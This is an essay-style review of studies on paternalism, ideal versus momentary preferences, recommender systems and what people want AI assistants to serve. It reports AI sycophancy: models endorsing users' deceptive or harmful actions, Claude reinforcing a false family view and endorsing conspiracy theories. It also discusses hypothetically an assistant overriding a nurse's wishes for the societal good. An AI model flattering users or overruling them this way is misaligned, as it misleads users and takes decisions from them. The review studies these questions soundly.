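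This result is less certain than the finding about how often people intervene. Brütt and Ernst had not planned this analysis, and the −£0.16 is only marginally significant. Patient people also tend to expect patience from others, especially from similar others, so the effects of their own patience and their expectations are hard to separate. In a simpler analysis without participants' expectations, the pattern reversed, and participants' own patience predicted their restrictions more strongly for similar choosers.

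A participant who acts on what she expects the chooser to pick may not be serving the chooser's ideals. Brütt and Ernst asked what choosers would pick from the full menu, which is a question about their momentary preferences. A participant could correctly predict that Clara will take the money today and allow it for that reason, without ever learning that Clara wishes someone would stop her.

Christians and Republicans were overrepresented in the group that restricted others most and was especially strict with people unlike themselves. Non-religious people and political independents were more likely to restrict no one. Bartling and colleagues had found no such political difference, perhaps because they told spectators exactly what the stakeholder would want, so the spectators' own values had less influence.

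How much the chooser knows may also matter. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) examines whether people who are better informed about their choices get more autonomy from those with power over them, and Brütt and Ernst summarize the finding as less paternalism toward better-informed people.

### Laws about smoking, food and saving

Participants in these experiments never had to live under their own restrictions. Laws usually apply to the people who support them, although a non-smoker gives up nothing under a cigarette ban. In *Free to choose or free to lose?*, Lassen and Mahler (2022) used a survey in which interviewers asked 5,411 Danes whether the state should legislate to affect smoking, unhealthy eating, pension saving and access to interest-only mortgages. In each case, what is attractive now may conflict with what a person wants in the long run. Lassen and Mahler linked the answers to official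 records of respondents' pension contributions and mortgages, so they did not have to rely on self-reports for those two subjects.

On all four subjects, the people whose behavior a law would target opposed it more than others did. A second survey found the same across nine Western democracies. Self-interest explains part of this, since a contented smoker has nothing to gain from a law against smoking. But the pattern also held among people who said they had problems with self-control, and who might have welcomed help. Evidently, people can want to smoke less without wanting the state to make them. The question is still open, however, because two earlier studies of health policy, cited by Lassen and Mahler, found more support among people who reported such problems.

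Lassen and Mahler also compared attitudes toward coercive laws with attitudes toward nudges, which steer people while leaving every option open. They conclude that the people these laws target object mainly to losing their freedom to choose. This is consistent with what the spectators in Bartling and colleagues' study did on behalf of strangers. The interviewer introduced the questions by asking whether the state should "decide over people's actions", which may have encouraged this objection.

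According to Lassen and Mahler, supporters of the laws mostly wanted to help the people affected, though for smoking and food they also cared about what other people's bad habits cost taxpayers. Support was higher among educated people, left-wing voters and those who trusted the government.

People therefore seem more willing to accept such laws for others than for themselves, but the evidence is indirect because it compares smokers with non-smokers, who differ in many ways besides smoking. A more direct test would ask the same people which restrictions they would accept on their own weaknesses and which on their neighbors'.

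### When a patient contradicts her earlier self

Some bioethical studies compare decisions about oneself with decisions about others. They concern advance directives, documents in which people say what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated a problem with these directives through Margo, a woman with severe dementia who seems happy. Suppose Margo once said that if she developed dementia, she would not want treatment for a life-threatening illness. She now has such an illness and asks for treatment. The traditional view in law and bioethics is that doctors should follow her earlier wish, because she could understand and weigh the decision when she made it.

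*New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2022) describes an experiment by Brian Earp, Ivar Hannikainen, Samuel Dale and Stephen Latham on a similar case. A woman called Robin signs a directive refusing treatment, develops dementia, appears content with her life, and then gets a fatal disease that doctors could easily cure. Participants said whether Robin was still her true self and whether she should receive treatment. Those who thought she was still her true self generally wanted doctors to treat her despite the directive, while those who thought she was not were divided and more often deferred to it.

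Participants who believed Robin was still herself were more likely to favor her present wishes over her earlier, better-reasoned ones. Toomey suggests that people may think someone who is still herself has simply changed her mind, which she is entitled to do.

Another possible explanation is that participants just wanted to save a happy woman's life, and then called her present self the true one because that supported saving her. Ruling this out requires a case in which the later self refuses treatment. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues included one in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*. They asked 1,445 Americans to imagine that a stranger, their best friend or they themselves had expressed a wish about treatment and then, many years later, with advanced Alzheimer's disease, expressed the opposite wish. The table shows how many participants followed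 the later wish and how many thought the patient was still his or her true self.

| Patient | Later wants treatment: followed / still true self | Later refuses treatment: followed / still true self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger | 78% / 75% | 64% / 59% |
| Best friend | 77% / 70% | 63% / 62% |
| Oneself | 59% / 51% | 54% / 53% |

Most participants followed the later wish in every case, even when it meant letting the patient die. When the later self wanted treatment, participants who thought the patient was still the true self were more likely to provide it, whoever the patient was. When the later self refused treatment, the link between true-self judgments and following the patient's wish was weaker for a stranger and undetectable for a best friend or oneself. These results give some support to the idea that the true self has the authority to change its mind, but participants' desire to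 save a life may explain much of the original result.

To keep the stories plausible, Toomey and colleagues described patients who wanted treatment as generally happy and those who refused it as generally depressed. Participants were more likely to think a stranger was his or her true self when happy than when depressed, so they may have been judging the mood as much as the wish.

Participants were noticeably less willing to follow the later wish when they imagined themselves as the patient than when the patient was someone else. They were also less inclined to think that their own future self with dementia would still be their true self. Toomey and colleagues think this is because people know their present selves directly, and so notice the contrast with the future self, but tend to presume that other people remain who they were. Knowing the patient well apparently doesn't have the same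 effect, because participants treated their best friends almost exactly like strangers.

This finding is compatible with the surveys about laws, in which people resisted restrictions on their own behavior. The smoker objects to other people deciding for him, while the participants who held to their earlier wish were enforcing their own decision. All the participants were also 51 or younger and were imagining an illness they did not have, so the study includes only the earlier self's view and no answers from people living with the illness.

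## How do users react when a system serves their ideal preferences?

People who restrict a stranger's options have to guess what the stranger ideally wants, and they often rely on their own ideals. Designers of a recommendation system can instead ask users about their ideals. The system can then put a novel that fits those ideals at the top of the screen and still leave videos a swipe away. Whether users say they like the result depends on what researchers ask them and when.

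### A recommender trained on ideals

Khambatta and colleagues built two recommenders from their survey, in which 898 people reported their actual and ideal preferences among 52 articles and rated how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. For each of ten articles, the researchers trained one model to predict actual preference and another to predict ideal preference, using only the "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42. The predictions were rough, but the article a model ranked highest was among the participant's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with the 30% expected from a random pick among the ten.

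In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles in the same two ways and then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to get the article that the "actual" model predicted they would most want to read, the one that the "ideal" model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal.

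Participants rated the recommendation, then chose to read either the recommended article or one drawn at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article and rated the experience. Most ratings in the table use a seven-point scale. The last column is calculated from the published t-values, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article | Difference (Cohen's d) |
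| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
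| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

People given an ideal-preference article enjoyed it less but felt better off for having read it. Both differences were modest, and the gain was somewhat larger than the loss. The smallest changes were in the outcomes that matter most to a company. A platform that switched to ideal preferences would lose almost a quarter of its clicks, while users say they would pay an extra 35 cents a month.

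The click rates also show that people's ideals can have little influence on their choices. Of the people who received an ideal-preference article, 60% preferred a random one. Many of them still reported feeling better off for reading the article they had tried to avoid, because the benefits did not depend on whether people had chosen it.

Some of the gain in feeling better off may come from the wording of the questions. A person who says she would ideally read about personal finance probably believes such articles are good for her. When she later says reading one made her better off, she may be repeating that belief instead of reporting an effect of the article. Willingness to pay and willingness to return are less prone to this problem, and they showed the smallest gains.

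### What one session leaves open

Each participant read one article in one sitting, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who read finance tips went on to save money, or still thought the time well spent a week later. It also cannot show how people would react if every recommendation served their ideal preferences. They might welcome one such article but delete the app after ten, or they might come to like such articles. There is weak evidence for the second possibility. Among people who had declined the recommended article and read it anyway, those given an ideal-preference article said they were more likely to read similar ones in future, by 0.27 points out of seven.

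Real platforms also offer much stronger temptations. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the training data, the ideal model's picks scored 14.8 points higher than the actual model's picks on the 100-point ideal scale, but only 4.4 points lower on the actual scale. So serving people's ideals meant giving them only slightly less of what they wanted in the moment. A video app with millions of videos and years of data about the man could probably find something he wants far more than his novel, and he would give up more if the app served his ideals instead. The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the two systems may differ less on ordinary content.

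Only a trial on a working platform could show whether users stay. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. Platforms still use these answers sparingly, partly because users click far more often than they fill in surveys.

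### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, when its main feed ranked posts by how likely a user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants read both sets in mixed order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

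The chronological tweets already reflect users' choices of whom to follow. The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than these (by 0.47 standard deviations), and were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

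Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), and wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Yet Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People were evidently engaging with political material they said they would rather not see.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted, out of the roughly twenty the user had rated. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's timeline, and there were fewer tweets by political opponents.

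A conservative who used such a feed would therefore see fewer liberals and fewer insults to conservatives, but about as many insults to liberals. He may want this. Milli and colleagues raise the possibility that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate. If it is, asking users what they want, or even asking them to think it over, would not necessarily remove it.

The pool of twenty tweets limits this finding, since half of them came from the engagement algorithm and may have included few civil tweets from opponents. No one actually used the third timeline, which the researchers assembled afterward from answers about single tweets. Each answer was yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their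 own side. This variant still shows users only tweets they rated as highly as the alternatives, but the designers now choose among tied tweets according to their own values.

The question about tweets also differed from Khambatta and colleagues' question about ideals. A user could say he wants to see more tweets mocking his opponents without thinking he would ideally spend an evening reading them. The audit shows that what users say they want differs from what they click on, but not what a feed based on their ideals would contain.

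### Do people like an AI that flatters them?

An AI assistant can serve a user's momentary preference by telling them they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to flatter or agree too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

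In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Participants with the endorsing AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The pattern was the same in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict as the person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

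Some participants described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may therefore have rated it highly because they wanted an impartial opinion and thought they were getting one, rather than because they wanted flattery.

The design also leaves some doubt about whether praise attracted people or criticism put them off, because it had no neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the flattering one. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

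More flattery does not always earn higher ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the ordinary model, which already tended to agree with users. In a separate test, a simulated user pressed the models to change their answers. The accuracy-first version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

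Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a slight dislike of extra flattery. Its 1,500 participants rated an ordinary chatbot marginally more useful and enjoyable than one told to make them feel confident in their leanings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read answers about personal and work conflicts. They found critical answers the least warm, but in most cases perceived warmth fell again when the answers became openly flattering.

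These results fit together if people want some validation and current models already supply about as much as they want. People would then prefer a flattering AI to one that disapproves, or to a neutral one after researchers have removed every affirming phrase, but would have little preference for it over an ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann reach a similar conclusion. A company that trains its model on user ratings would have little reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there.

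### What flattery does afterward

The case against flattery depends on what people do after a conversation, and ratings only record how the conversation felt. Cheng and colleagues' best evidence of what people do afterward is the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of participants whose AI had disapproved of their behavior apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed it. The other measures are intentions that participants reported right after reading the AI's answers.

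The disapproving AI could account for much of this difference by persuading people to apologize when they otherwise would not have. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related effect in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, participants who talked to a flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral AI.

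Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some participants used no AI, and the rest had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. At every stage, people who used the flattering AI felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were almost as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), though they spent as much time with others. Small differences like this could matter if they grew over years of use, but the study was too short to show whether they do.

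In decisions with money at stake, flattery did less harm. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as investing or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot flattered people but also mentioned things they had overlooked. It brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy in tasks that had a right answer. A more flattering version had almost no moderating effect (0.03), so people's choices ended up about where they would have been without any AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had instead predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

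The two kinds of experiment may have produced different results because people have less at stake emotionally in an investment task than in a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann expect flattery to be more dangerous when a person's identity or pride is involved.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave exchanges that showed these signs a thumbs-up more often than usual, but ratings were lower where users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent Claude's drafts to partners, relatives or former partners and quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such cases were very rare, though the method could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the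 same conversation. Regret is also an imperfect guide to harm, since most of the users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed continued to believe them.

### Not knowing what one wants, and wanting to want something else

If clicks and ratings reward things that people later regret, designers might rely instead on what people say they want, but this requires people to know what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* by Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), 50 people who regularly handle email at work compared pairs of emails and picked the one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the other person and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people clearly preferred help with emails that took effort to write (a correlation of .60), while urgency had no overall effect. But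 when participants ranked the four factors afterward, urgency came first on average.

The mistake is smaller than it sounds, because participants thought urgency and effort mattered about equally. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, where 1 is the most important of the four factors. Lai and colleagues also compared simple rules for predicting the choices.

| Rule for predicting a choice | Accuracy |
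| --- | --- |
| Always guess the more common answer | 55.2% |
| Weight factors by participants' own rankings | 57.7% |
| Weight all four factors equally | 58.9% |
| Weight factors by their influence on actual choices | 61.3% |

Weighting the factors by participants' own rankings was less accurate than weighting them all equally, but even the best rule was wrong more than a third of the time. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behavior instead of surveys.

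That advice makes sense for a writing assistant but not for the man in bed. The participants with the emails misjudged what influenced them, but none had said they wished urgency influenced them more, so a system that learned from their choices would give them help where they wanted it. The man, by contrast, may know that he will watch the next video, and a system that learned from his choices would serve the desire he wants to be rid of. A mismatch between survey answers and behavior can come from either situation, and the two call for opposite remedies.

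Khambatta and colleagues' training participants rated both their actual and ideal preferences for every article, which partly separates failing to notice a temptation from misjudging what is beneficial. Someone who rates an article about a paternity scandal 80 for "actually" and 20 for "ideally" has noticed that it tempts her, but she could still be wrong that a finance article will do her any good.

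It is harder to say which situation explains the results of *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The study analyzed data from 1,396 people, who first rated how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on, and later rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Judging by measured features of the text, such as words meant to indicate factual content, people showed little sign of rewarding the qualities they had called important. Features the survey had not mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to the ratings.

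But people who gave a quality high priority did tend to favor models that other participants saw as strong in that quality. Perhaps they could recognize factual answers that the researchers' word counts missed, in which case the mismatch lies partly in the measurement. Chen and colleagues also consider that people may have limited insight into their own judgments, that they may want different things in different conversations, or that some models seem better at everything.

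More specific requests were a better guide to how people rated answers. People who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, including in other conversations, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. So a designer may learn little from a user saying she wants "helpful" answers, but he can learn what to change when she complains that the last answer was too long.

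None of these studies asked people whether they approved of their own pattern of choices. A researcher could show a participant that she consistently rates longer answers higher and ask whether she wants the AI to keep writing them. If the pattern surprises her but she is content with it, she had only failed to predict her own choices. If she says that long answers impress her and she wishes they didn't, she has an unwelcome preference, and designers would need a reason to keep serving it.

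### Why Brown thinks a system has to ask

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that today's recommendation systems prevent people from being authentic because the systems rely on people's behavior. Brown draws on Frankfurt in holding that authenticity is partly a matter of acting on desires one endorses. For example, a frustrated lawyer who chose her career to please her parents wants to go to work, at least enough to do it every day, but she does not endorse that desire because she wants to be a painter.

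Social media feeds largely rank posts by predicted behavior. Brown quotes a simplified formula that gives a weight of 1 to the probability that a user will like a post, 3 to the probability of a comment and 10 to the probability of a share, with additions for time spent and deductions for clickbait and other low-quality material. The formula does not account for whether the user is glad to have these reactions. Someone who is content to watch videos until 2 a.m. and someone who wishes he could stop leave the same record, so a system that relies only on this record will recommend the same next video to both, strengthening the desire the second person is trying to resist. More data of the same kind would improve the prediction of what he watches without showing what he thinks of it. Brown therefore argues for recommenders that users can control, so that people can tell the system which of their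 desires to serve.

Some behavior is more informative than Brown's argument implies. A man who sets a time limit on an app, or deletes it every Sunday night and reinstalls it on Friday, gives good evidence that he wants to use it less. In Khambatta and colleagues' study, people's ratings of what they would read now or save for later predicted their ideals moderately well. But the models could do this only because 898 other people had first stated their ideals. Designers can ask less often, but they still need some people's answers to learn which behavior signals an unwelcome desire.

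Asking people about their ideal preferences can also change those preferences. Brown accepts that people partly create their second-order desires, and imagines that the lawyer became frustrated only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practicing law. An app that asks the man every night whether he would rather be reading might create a wish he did not have before. Brown thinks such a wish can still be authentic if the man understands himself well enough to form desires that suit him. Recommendations can help people understand themselves, as a friend's advice can, but only if people know the reasons behind them. A man whose feed fills with fishing videos may start to wonder whether he is an outdoors person. If the app explains that it chose them because he once paused on a clip of a trout, he can stop wondering. Brown therefore wants recommenders to be explainable as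 well as controllable.

User controls also have to be effective. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users with such controls still struggled to get recommendations that matched what they said they wanted.

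## What do people say an AI assistant should serve?

Besides recommending posts, an AI assistant may give moral advice, plan a career or spend its user's money, so its designers have to decide more generally whose wishes it should follow. Eric Landgrebe, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn asked 1,000 Americans this question in a survey published in March 2023. They ran it before ChatGPT was released, when few participants could have used anything like the systems they were judging.

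### Five sets of instructions

Participants considered three imaginary systems. The personal assistant might have to say whether an abortion is morally acceptable, recommend a career or buy furniture with the user's credit card. The government advisor would deal with matters such as abortion law and tax policy. Companies or individuals could buy the robot as a co-worker, for instance to design a suspension bridge. For each system, the researchers offered five ways of setting its instructions. Some questions were about what the AI should do, and others about how much participants would trust an AI designed that way. The table gives the options for the assistant.

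| The assistant's instructions should be | Whose view decides | Does anyone's view get improved first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "whatever the company who made the assistant wants them to be" | The company's | No |
| "determined by the AI asking a wide range of people what they prefer" | The public's | No |
| "determined solely by the values of the people using the assistant" | The users' | No |
| to do what the AI believes users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it" | The users' | Yes, by long thought |
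| to weigh many possible results and then do whatever the AI thinks "will have the best societal outcome" | The AI's | The AI works out what is best |

The best societal outcome came first and did well for all three systems. The company's wishes came last, and did especially badly when participants said which AI they would trust. The order of the other three options depended on the system. Users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but less well for the government advisor, probably because an advisor's users are officials whose decisions bind everyone else.

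Landgrebe and his co-authors also found that instructions involving reflection generally did better than the others. They concluded that people may be open to aligning AI with reflection procedures (processes for coming up with better values). *Aligned with who?*, a summary of the results, calls this openness surprising and tentatively encouraging, and says that participants' favorite option seems to give the AI the most power to decide.

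### Society's good and the user's second thoughts

The favorite option is a form of indirect normativity, since the AI has to work out what is best, but it doesn't require the AI to serve anyone's idealized preferences. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to help her leave a remote clinic for a better-paid job in the city. An assistant that follows her values helps her if the move fits what she cares about. One that follows what she would do after thinking for a very long time has to predict whether she would still leave. One that aims at the best societal outcome might try to keep her at the clinic because the district has no other nurse, even if she would choose the city however long she thought about it.

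A participant who prefers the societal option may think that neither the nurse's present wishes nor her considered ones should settle the matter. The option's wording also gives it an advantage, because hardly anyone opposes the best outcome and each participant can decide what "best" means. A liberal and a conservative could both choose it for the abortion question and expect opposite answers.

Only the option about long thought describes what users themselves would want under better conditions. The fair comparison is between that option and users' own values in the assistant setting, where the user is the person most affected. The researchers do not single out this comparison in their stated findings. Their general result in favor of reflection includes the popular societal option, which could account for much of it. Users' own values also did well for the assistant. The survey therefore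 gives no clear evidence that people would rather have an assistant follow what its users would conclude after long thought than what those users value now.

Even a large gap between these two options would be hard to interpret, because they differ in more than reflection. The option about values includes the word "solely", which rules out everyone else's interests and may make it sound selfish. The option about long thought concerns what users would do rather than what they value, and it relies on what "the AI believes".

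A person's values can also differ from a momentary preference. A man who scrolls at midnight may value reading, so an assistant that followed his present values could already suggest a novel. None of the five options was simply to do what the user asks. Participants also did not have to imagine the assistant refusing a request. They could read the option about long thought as describing an assistant that does the thinking for them, and approve of it without wanting to be overruled.

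A single rating for the assistant is also hard to interpret because it covers three sample tasks that suit different instructions. Most people buying a sofa presumably want the sofa they asked for, while someone choosing a career might welcome help finding out what she would want on reflection.

### A wise and obedient machine

Landgrebe and his co-authors described the assistant as "extremely wise and powerful", smarter than the smartest people and very good at understanding emotions. It was neither good nor evil, but excelled at carrying out the intent of its instructions. This description removes two strong reasons not to let an AI act on one's idealized preferences: it might guess them wrong, and it might secretly serve someone else.

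Removing these worries makes sense in a survey about which target people would choose. But it also favors the two options that rely on the AI's beliefs, because participants have just been told that those beliefs are wise. Someone who would trust such an assistant to predict her conclusions might not trust any assistant she can actually use.

Current assistants differ even in their predictions of what users want when they ask a question, which is much easier to predict than what they would want after a very long time to think. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models predict from people's personal questions whether each person wanted to work the matter out alone, learn something lasting or get a fast answer. Three proprietary models predicted "a fast answer" for 49–58% of the questions, while four smaller models with publicly available weights did so for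 0–8%. The two groups cannot both be right about what the same people wanted.

For the 2023 survey, researchers ran four trials in which they asked participants for examples of what the AIs could and could not do, and the answers indicated that people had misunderstood. They surveyed the full sample only after a fifth trial suggested that a revised description had worked. The four failed trials show how unfamiliar the scenario was in 2022. By 2026, as Cheng and colleagues note, conversational AI was reaching more than a billion people a month, so a repeat of the survey would include many people who have had good and bad advice from an assistant.

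The researchers recruited the sample through Positly, an online platform, and do not describe it as representative of the United States. People who take paid online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans. The wording of the options may matter more than the sample, though. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, report that the core results of their earlier work weakened when questions were worded adversarially, for example by describing decision-makers with moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's.

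### What people ask for in their own words

Researchers can avoid suggesting answers by letting people write their own instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each had imagined giving an AI core principles that it would always try to follow, and described in two to five sentences how it should and should not behave.

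Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and keeping people safe (21%). Only nine people asked for wisdom, the quality that the 2023 survey had assigned to its assistant.

These answers bear on idealized preferences only indirectly, because nobody had to choose between what a user asks for and what the user would want on reflection. The list of values that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used to classify the answers also has no category for serving users' considered wishes, so they would have counted a request for an AI that "helps me become who I want to be" under a broader category.

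About 18% of respondents opposed an AI that influences its users, a category that includes biased answers. They objected partly because they thought people should make their own decisions, and some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Acting on a prediction of what a user would conclude would seem to go against this wish, but helping the user reach a conclusion might not. In addition, 10% of respondents asked for diversity, often meaning that the AI should present several viewpoints.

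Other respondents proposed defaults that users could change, with phrases such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". For them, a user's current request should take priority over a general principle, at least on matters such as tone and language. But some also named things the AI should never do, even if the user asks.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the answers "top of mind" preferences. The answers averaged 40 words, and participants typically finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Classifying the answers also took a lot of judgment. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the sample agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

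For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible.

Many people first mentioned productivity but talked about life outside work when asked the follow-up question. For example, a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family. A white-collar worker in Colombia said efficiency at work had made it possible "to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Anthropic classified 19% of people as mainly wanting to do better and more meaningful work, 14% as wanting personal growth or wellbeing, another 14% as wanting help managing their lives, and 11% as wanting free time.

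This comes closer to separating an immediate request from the purpose behind it. But the two rarely conflict in these accounts, because automating email helps the worker get home to cook. They would conflict if he kept asking the assistant for help with one more report until his mother had gone to bed. Anthropic did not ask what the assistant should do in that case, so these interviews are also only indirect evidence.

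The interviewer also asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to people's values. Among respondents, 22% worried about a loss of human autonomy and 16% about a decline in their own or others' thinking. Similar shares worried that AI is too restricted, including by paternalistic filters (11.7%), and that it is too agreeable (10.8%). One American who found it too agreeable said that Claude had reinforced a false view of family problems and "should have been more critical of me". An assistant that opposed users more often might reassure that person but annoy those who already find AI paternalistic.

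With so many interviews, random error is tiny, but everyone in the sample already used Claude and chose to talk to it. They described their hopes before their worries. Claude then sorted the answers by assigning each person a single main hope, so someone who wanted both to earn more and to work less would count in only one category.

Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, begin by distinguishing the long-term preferences that people express from the immediate desires that they often regret. They report two studies with a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. In one, people said what they aspired to use AI for and where it had helped them do more. They mostly valued help with completing tasks, finding information and learning, and less often mentioned social or emotional benefits. In the other, people who felt more able to shape an AI's answers also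 felt more in control and reported larger gains.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that designers should put users' agency first. The studies support asking users about their aspirations, but they measure only those aspirations and people's sense of control, not what people want when an aspiration conflicts with a request. The link between control and benefit is also a correlation, and getting more out of AI may make people feel more in control. Self-reported gains may not last, either. Beacock (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, warns that an immediate boost to people's sense of agency may not increase their capacity in the long term.

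*What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered divisive questions, such as how an AI should advise someone about abortion, and judged which values were wiser. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often ranked highest. Eighty-nine percent of participants considered the result fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people can regard some values as better informed than others, which is part of what idealization requires. But participants were choosing values to guide advice to everyone, and the trial did not test whether a particular user would want an AI to put those values ahead of her own.

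### Permission before action

The question becomes more practical with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money, because a user can ignore bad advice but may not be able to undo a bank transfer. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that gathers public views on AI, surveyed more than a thousand people about agents. Its announcement of the survey, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, lists convenience, privacy, speed, effectiveness and oversight as the values to trade off.

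According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters such as money, medical care and family logistics, even if asking makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI makes an error. The write-up does not give the questions' full wording or explain how the organization recruited participants.

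This survey contrasts speed with control, so it does not show whether people want agents to serve momentary or reflective preferences. An agent that must ask permission could serve either. The nurse's agent could conclude that she would probably regret leaving the clinic, tell her so and wait for her decision. It could not cancel her application, even if it was confident she would thank it later. Requiring permission therefore limits how an agent may act on idealized preferences more than which preferences it may consider.

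Quick survey answers might exaggerate this caution, since people may imagine the worst when they know little about agents. In a November 2025 forum described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed agents in small groups. They remained cautious about medical and financial uses, but were more open to them if the agent needed approval before completing an action.

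Participants also favored agents that adapt to a user's culture, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they wanted users to tell the agent about their culture directly, rather than have it inferred automatically from location or language. An AI that serves idealized preferences has to infer them, because users may not have formed those preferences yet. But guessing a woman's customs from her postcode is much cruder than predicting what she would decide after careful thought, so people who dislike crude guesses might accept better ones.

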